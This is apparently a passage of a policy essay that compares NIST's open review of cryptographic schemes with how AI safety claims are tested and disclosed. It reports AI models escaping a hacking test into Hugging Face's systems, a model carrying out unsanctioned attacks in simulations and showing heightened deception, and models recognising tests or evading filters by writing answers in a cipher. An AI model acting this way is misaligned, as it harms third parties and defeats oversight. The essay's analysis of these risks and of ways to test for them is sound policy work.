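- In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. They also proposed a standard form for reports and a shared system for passing them on, because one flaw may affect models from several companies.
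- The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) commits the companies that sign its safety chapter not to retaliate against independent evaluators who keep to certain conditions. A company may normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Signing is voluntary, and companies choose which evaluators to accept under criteria that they must publish.
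- In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, published a safe harbour for companies to adopt. A company that does so agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the company controls.

The 30-day limit would make the biggest difference, because it would stop a company from suppressing a result. But all three depend on companies agreeing to take part, and none lets outsiders test an AI system as freely as anyone can attack a NIST candidate.

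Cryptanalysts may now lose some of that freedom. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from December 2026, says that the NSA is considering rules for cryptography research with AI. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. If compulsory, they would be the tightest US restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s. The government tried then to control the export of encryption software, Bernstein fought the controls in court, and the attempt eventually failed.

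The NSA's proposals also include limits on what commercial AI users can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are a sensible defense against criminals, but AI models have become some of the best cryptanalysts available. If the safeguards keep outsiders from using them for this work, public review of NIST's remaining candidates will be weaker than it could be. A rule that exempts schemes not yet in use would be hard to apply. FAEST, for example, is only a candidate, but its security depends on AES, which is widely used.

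### When an attack affects systems in use

AI companies disclosed three sets of cryptographic findings in the second half of 2026, and they published less when more was at stake.

| Finding | Who depended on the scheme | Who heard first | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Nobody | HAWK's designers, in June | Everything, including code, on July 28 |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Many people, but the attack is far from practical | Outside cryptographers, on November 16 | Full papers, on November 30 |
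| Weaknesses in older cryptography | Many people | The US government | That the weaknesses exist, in December |

Anthropic also gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its HAWK results, and it posted the attack to NIST's public list when it published the papers. In the same announcement, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found weaknesses in systems people rely on.

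That had happened by December 2. US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately made such discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Neither announcement named an algorithm.

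The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters's sources said that Google had also done so in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. On December 6, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

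There is a good case for withholding the methods. Criminals and foreign governments could use a practical attack at once, while defenders would need years to replace the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". AI companies reason similarly when they keep weights and safeguard details private. Cryptography gives them some support, because its tradition of openness works best on schemes nobody uses yet.

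Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but not a pause in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls it essential to handle discoveries responsibly when they could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess and fix the problem. But she argues that discovery should not be slowed, because cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

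Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the history of DES supports it. When academics published a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis, a member of the DES design team revealed that the team had already known about it and designed the cipher to resist it. A government that stops its own companies from looking for weaknesses can't tell whether others have already found them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser on this point in their statement. That is odd if both had paused their research.

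Silence also harms defenders. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the public has had to work from hints. The NSA's guidance listed methods that operators of classified systems should remove. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the hidden finding might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographer's sense. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed this.

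Soghoian fears that organisations will rush to replace everything and cause outages. He understands that the experts who know the details have been sworn to secrecy, and he wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. He would also like NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. In its one short statement, on December 3, NIST called for a faster move to the post-quantum standards but named no affected algorithm.

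Withholding the methods for a time is easier to defend than withholding the algorithm's name. Defenders need the name to decide what to replace first, and attackers can read the NSA's list as well as Valsorda can. Publishing the name would still show attackers where to look, and AI models might help them find the rest. But it would help them less as guesses about the algorithm converge, and defenders will have no confirmation until it is named.

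Anthropic and OpenAI have also not announced when the secrecy will end. When security researchers find a bug in software, they usually tell the maker first and set a deadline for publishing. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days for a fix. The deadline for a flaw in a cryptographic standard would have to be longer, because standards take much longer to replace.

Outsiders can't check the claim. Someone who can forge signatures in practice could prove it without revealing the method, but the companies apparently can't forge them yet. VandeHei reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public therefore has to trust the companies and agencies that have seen the evidence, much as readers of METR's October review had to trust its account of the examples Anthropic left out.

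### How open is NIST's own process?

NIST's openness is partly a response to earlier failures. Its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked the public for encryption algorithms in 1973 and eventually adopted DES, which IBM had submitted. People suspected the NSA of interfering. Walter Tuchman, who led the work at IBM, said in 1978 that the agency "did not dictate a single wire". The NSA's director also denied tampering.

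An internal NSA history that Bernstein quotes gives a different account. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher. It helped strengthen DES against everything except brute force, a search through every possible key, but it also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which made a brute-force search 256 times easier than it would have been with 64.

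The public learned these details only because a nonprofit, the National Security Archive, filed requests and appeals from 2006 onwards that forced the government to release parts of the history. DES had come from a public call for proposals and its specification was public, but for about 30 years outsiders could not see who had shaped it or why.

The Dual EC generator was a worse failure, and it didn't come from a competition. The NSA developed it, and in 2006 NIST recommended it as one of four ways for software to produce random numbers, from which computers make secret keys. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not adequately explain where the recommended points came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that someone might know a secret number linking the two points. That person could use a small amount of the generator's output to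 predict everything it produced afterwards.

Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone had kept such a number, and NIST left the generator in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested the agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual EC and later removed it.

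NIST asked an advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. The committee reported in 2014 that procedural weaknesses had led to the generator's inclusion, and wrote that it "strongly encourages standard development through open competitions, where appropriate". NIST announced the post-quantum process two years later. A competition would probably have helped, since rivals would have had a reason to object to the unexplained points. But Dual EC was already public and outsiders had found its flaw within about a year, so the failure was in NIST's response. Publishing an AI system would likewise be of limited use if nobody had to act on what attackers found.

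Bernstein argues that the NSA's part in the post-quantum process has not been public enough. In 2020 NIST told its mailing list that it had shown the NSA its report on the third-round candidates before publishing it. It said that the agency's comments had not changed any decision, and that NIST alone made the choices, using public information. Bernstein used the Freedom of Information Act to request records of the NSA's involvement, and in August 2022 he sued NIST for failing to hand them over. NIST has since released records in stages. Bernstein has posted them online and says they show that the NSA had a larger role than NIST had admitted.

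Nobody has published evidence that the NSA weakened any of the schemes NIST selected. International teams of academics and companies designed them, and outsiders have been attacking them for years, so a deliberate flaw would have been harder to insert than in DES. Bernstein's complaint is still reasonable, because after DES and Dual EC people have grounds to want the records themselves. He should not have needed a lawsuit to get them.

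Bernstein tried stricter rules in CAESAR, a cipher competition he organised that ran from 2014 to 2019. Submitters had to analyse how someone could hide a weakness in their design and state that they had not hidden one. The selection committee had to base its decisions on published analyses, and submitters who lobbied its members in private could expect disqualification.

CAESAR's committee did not publish its own analyses. Bernstein thought that a duty to publish would have discouraged experts from joining. Someone who privately gives a cipher a 60% chance of being secure may not want to be criticized for that estimate if the cipher fails. CAESAR and NIST therefore kept some of their deliberations private while publishing the candidates and the attacks on them. Bernstein could use these publications to count how many of NIST's choices had failed. Nobody outside government can make the same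 count for the AI models that the NSA has reportedly examined.

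## Which parts of the process could be used for AI safety claims?

AI developers could adopt some parts of NIST's process without the others. Committing to a claim before testing and withdrawing a system after a break make sense only for claims where people can agree on what counts as a break, and these are mostly claims about safeguards. A public record of comments and published reasons for decisions would help with vaguer claims too. Most of these practices already exist in partial form, but the company that makes a claim about an AI system usually also tests the claim and decides what happens if it fails.

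### A claim fixed before testing

Claims about safeguards are the easiest to define in advance. Suppose a developer promises that fewer than 1 in 100 skilled people with ordinary accounts could get its model to reveal a secret string, given 1,000 attempts each. That promise specifies the permitted actions, the winning condition, the attacker's budget and the failure probability. If 300 such people tried and all failed, the result would support the promise with 95% confidence. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest offered about ten cents in prizes per attempt, and at that rate 300,000 attempts would cost about $29,000. The developer would still have to argue that revealing the string is a fair stand-in for harm and that real attackers are no more skilled than the participants.

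The bigger drawback for a company is that it could publicly fail to keep a precise promise, an embarrassment its rivals can avoid by promising nothing. NIST removes that option by requiring every entrant to make a claim.

A developer can also state precisely that a model lacks some ability, if it names the tasks, the tools and the number of tries. Claims about how a model will behave have to be made much narrower. For example, a developer could promise that a model will not attack anyone outside the network in a particular hacking exercise. But no set of such promises would show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

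Frontier safety policies are the closest existing practice. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them as red lines that companies set in advance, requiring stronger security or safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's policy.

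As in NIST's process, the threshold is set before the test. But the company can change the threshold, and it also judges whether a model has crossed it, even when the evidence is as unclear as it was for Anthropic's July models.

### Known attacks and practice versions

Requiring a list of known attacks, with results, would also work for claims about safeguards. Developers commonly publish some jailbreak results when they release a model, but they choose which attacks to report. With a common list, readers would notice if a developer left out an attack that worked.

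A fixed list could also mislead readers, because a defense such as MetaSecAlign can stop nearly every standard attack and still fail against adaptive ones. Developers should therefore also have to report an attack adapted to their own defense, along with the hours and computation it took. Most of the cost would be skilled labor, which is scarce. Publishing working prompts would help criminals, so a developer might publish each type of attack with its success rate and give the exact prompts only to testers.

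For claims about conduct, the equivalent is a list of known failures to test for in every new model. AISI has begun to do something like this, publishing a report after the Mythos 5 incident on similar attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes the report's finding that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. No rule requires other developers to run such a test or publish the result.

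Teams that submit schemes to NIST also publish weakened versions, such as HAWK-256, for people to practice attacking. An AI developer could similarly publish a small model protected by the same kind of filter as its large one. If the small model contains no dangerous information, the developer can release its weights and the filter's full design, which avoids the strongest objection to opening AI systems to public testing.

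This would take few resources, but people would learn less from it than they did from HAWK-256, because cryptographers can calculate how an attack's running time grows with key size, and nobody has a comparable formula for AI safeguards. A filter might work well on a small model but fail on a large one that can write its answer in a cipher the filter can't decode.

Developers can also practise on a model with a flaw they planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Exercises like this suit claims about how a model behaves, because the organisers know the right answer and can measure how good the investigators are.

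### Comments, reasons and withdrawal

NIST posts relevant comments whether or not they prove anything, so this part of its process doesn't require agreement on what counts as a break. It would suit every kind of AI safety claim, including the broadest claims about conduct.

An incident in July 2026 shows what such a record might contain. OpenAI was running a hacking test on its own systems when the models broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ivezic (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full logs of its agents' actions so that researchers could study them. By August 1, Ivezic had found no public commitment from OpenAI to do so.

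Someone would have to host the record, remove dangerous details and sort good reports from bad ones. Sorting may become the largest expense. Ivezic, a security consultant, expects AI to produce credible attacks on cryptographic schemes faster than experts can check them, and wants attackers to submit results that a machine can verify. Many reports about an AI model's conduct could not be verified this way.

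California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a step towards an official record. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which will publish only anonymised summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the company found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

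Publishing the reasons for a decision matters most for broad claims about conduct, because no single test settles them and readers need to see how the evidence was weighed. It takes staff time and means giving up some commercial secrecy. Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's August post both give reasons, but each company is explaining its own decision. NIST explains its decisions about other people's work, though it says too little about the candidates it rejects.

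Withdrawal after a break is the most expensive part of the process to copy. HAWK's designers gave up a place in a competition, but an AI company may give up a product it has spent heavily to develop. Without a clear definition of a break, the company will also have a strong incentive to argue that none has occurred.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes something close to a withdrawal rule. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and tell other developers, who would pause related work. They would resume only after analysing the danger, adding precautions and meeting set safety thresholds. This is stricter than NIST's practice, since NIST kept MAYO and UOV in its competition after a single attack weakened both. It may also be harder to arrange, because an agreement between competitors to stop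 work can raise antitrust problems.

A government could impose withdrawal instead. In September, Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported that US Senate negotiators wanted to give the government that power and AI companies a legal duty of care. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

### HAWK and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behavior. Jackson adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

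| | HAWK | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Anthropic, an outsider | OpenAI |
| Who decided | HAWK's designers | OpenAI |
| Evidence | An attack on the scheme, demonstrated on HAWK-256 | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the public could check | The full argument, the code and the recovered key | Only the company's description |
| What followed | Eight candidates stayed in the competition | OpenAI kept working on the same base model |

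The makers made the decision in both cases, but HAWK's designers had little choice, since anyone could read the attack and NIST could itself have dropped the scheme. OpenAI could probably have released its model without the public learning how it had scored.

OpenAI deserves credit for stopping before any customer had used the model, which public review after release could not have achieved. Stopping also hurt the company. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

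Jackson still calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to a private company, because the next company may not stop. He also expected people to say that OpenAI was only trying to make its models sound powerful. He doubts this because investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety worries, but the public can't check. Neither he nor Beaumont reports a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard next time.

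AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day. The public had detailed outside evidence about a model already on the market, but almost none about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can test it, but they have no copy of GPT-6.1 Astra to compare it with. By contrast, HAWK's specification is still online, so if the designers repair the scheme, anyone will be able to see what they changed.

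### Current proposals for outside testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They had started work by November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require them at every frontier AI company.

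*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a public release or internal use through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

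This plan includes several things that make NIST's process work: outside attackers, a duty that applies to every competitor, and an authority that can remove what fails. But it leaves out the public, because only licensed or embedded testers would see the systems, and companies would give sensitive information to evaluators or regulators instead of publishing it.

Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors. This might give testers a fixed target for a while, as NIST's rounds do. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model for such research, but that is very short for a review like METR's.

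Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a more detailed case for embedded evaluators. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The paper points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. According to Apollo, tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face example supports its argument.

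Ivezic is more worried about who checks the evaluators. Anthropic worked with Irregular, an outside security company, to run the hacking tests that went wrong. A misunderstanding between the two left the test systems connected to the internet, and neither noticed. Ivezic compares AI evaluators to the firms that inspect companies that handle payment cards. After major breaches at companies that had passed inspection, the industry's standards council tightened its rules for inspectors.

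One proposal is for a body that registers AI evaluators, inspects their working papers, makes them disclose conflicts of interest and disciplines serious failures. No such body exists for AI. NIST's process has less need for one, because the researchers who attack the candidate algorithms publish their work and rivals check it.

For now, safety testing depends on companies agreeing to cooperate, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. It expressly does not require a licence.

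CAISI, NIST's AI centre, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. It seems well placed to host open review because NIST also runs the cryptographic process, but it could more easily review a specific safeguard in a specific product than a model as a whole. NIST's cryptographers compare candidates for a defined job, whereas an AI model can be used for many different ones. Christina Knight, a former adviser at CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, said on a Lawfare podcast that tests of an underlying model can't guarantee safety later, because safety depends on who uses the model and how.

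Each of these proposals would apply only a few parts of NIST's process to AI, and each leaves out either the full publication of the system or the right of anyone to attack it.

### Tournaments, and attackers who run out of ideas

People who work on AI alignment have also discussed tournaments between builders and breakers. A builder proposes a way to make advanced AI safe, a breaker tries to show that it would fail, and a judge moderates. The judges rank builders and breakers separately, and the best of each go on to the next round. To make the rankings fairer, a judge could watch two builders each face the same two breakers. Supporters hope that repeated tournaments would reveal which problems most proposals fail to solve.

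The tournaments would copy the rivalry in NIST's process and give people a reason to attack. Supporters think AI alignment lacks this incentive because solving a problem makes someone famous, while finding fault mostly annoys colleagues. One supporter offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind, and nobody accepted, although few people seem to have known about the offer. But a judge's opinion would decide each match, so a tournament would suit early research ideas better than a safety claim about a product.

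A participant with experience in computer security objected that breakers may run out of ideas, and people may then take their silence as proof that the proposal is safe. A leaderboard showing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken, which was also suggested in the discussion, would make this mistake easy, because a proposal that nobody had read could rank first.

A failed attack never makes a safety claim less likely to be true, but it may add little support beyond what an untested claim has. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being false. If attackers would find the flaw 60% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to about 29%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, their failure lowers it to about 49%. The harm comes when people treat that second result as a pass and remove other protections.

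Organisers can reduce this danger by planting flaws and counting how many the attackers find, as Marks and colleagues did on a small scale. They would then know whether the attackers find closer to 60% or 5% of flaws, at least of the kinds they thought to plant. Planting flaws doesn't solve the problem of a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. If a safe model and a deceptive one would both pass, the testers can't tell from the result which one they have.

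### How widely to use open review

Those who favour wide use of open adversarial review can point out that developers have been poor judges of their own defenses, and that flaws are often found by someone the developer would not have thought to ask. It may also be a mistake to wait for exact definitions before starting such a review. Cryptographers had been designing digital signatures for about a decade when, in 1988, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published the definition of forgery that NIST now uses. Attacks on the early schemes helped show what the definition had to cover.

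Delangue's call for "radical transparency" from OpenAI comes close to this position, though his company's business depends on openly shared models. The argument is good for research and for safeguards on harmless models. It is much weaker for systems that could do serious damage, because publishing an attack on one could endanger far more people than breaking an early signature scheme did.

Others would rely on audits, safety cases and incident records, as the proposals from Apollo and Amodei tend to. Their best argument is that the most serious failures may happen inside a company, where the public cannot test systems by attacking them. An investigator with an employee's access can read logs, question staff and check whether safeguards such as Anthropic's bioweapon filters are running. But everyone else has to trust the investigator, who often depends on the company for access or money.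 Publishing the investigators' methods and their disagreements with the company would reduce this problem without exposing the model.

A narrower position is to use open review only for claims where people can define what counts as a break. The organisers of the SaTML contest did this by having every team protect a secret string. With a definition, one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim, and skilled attackers don't waste time on claims they could never disprove.

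This is the best rule for deciding when a developer must withdraw something, but it would give companies a reason to promise only what is easy to test. A developer could protect its secret strings perfectly and still know very little about what its model does when it isn't being monitored.
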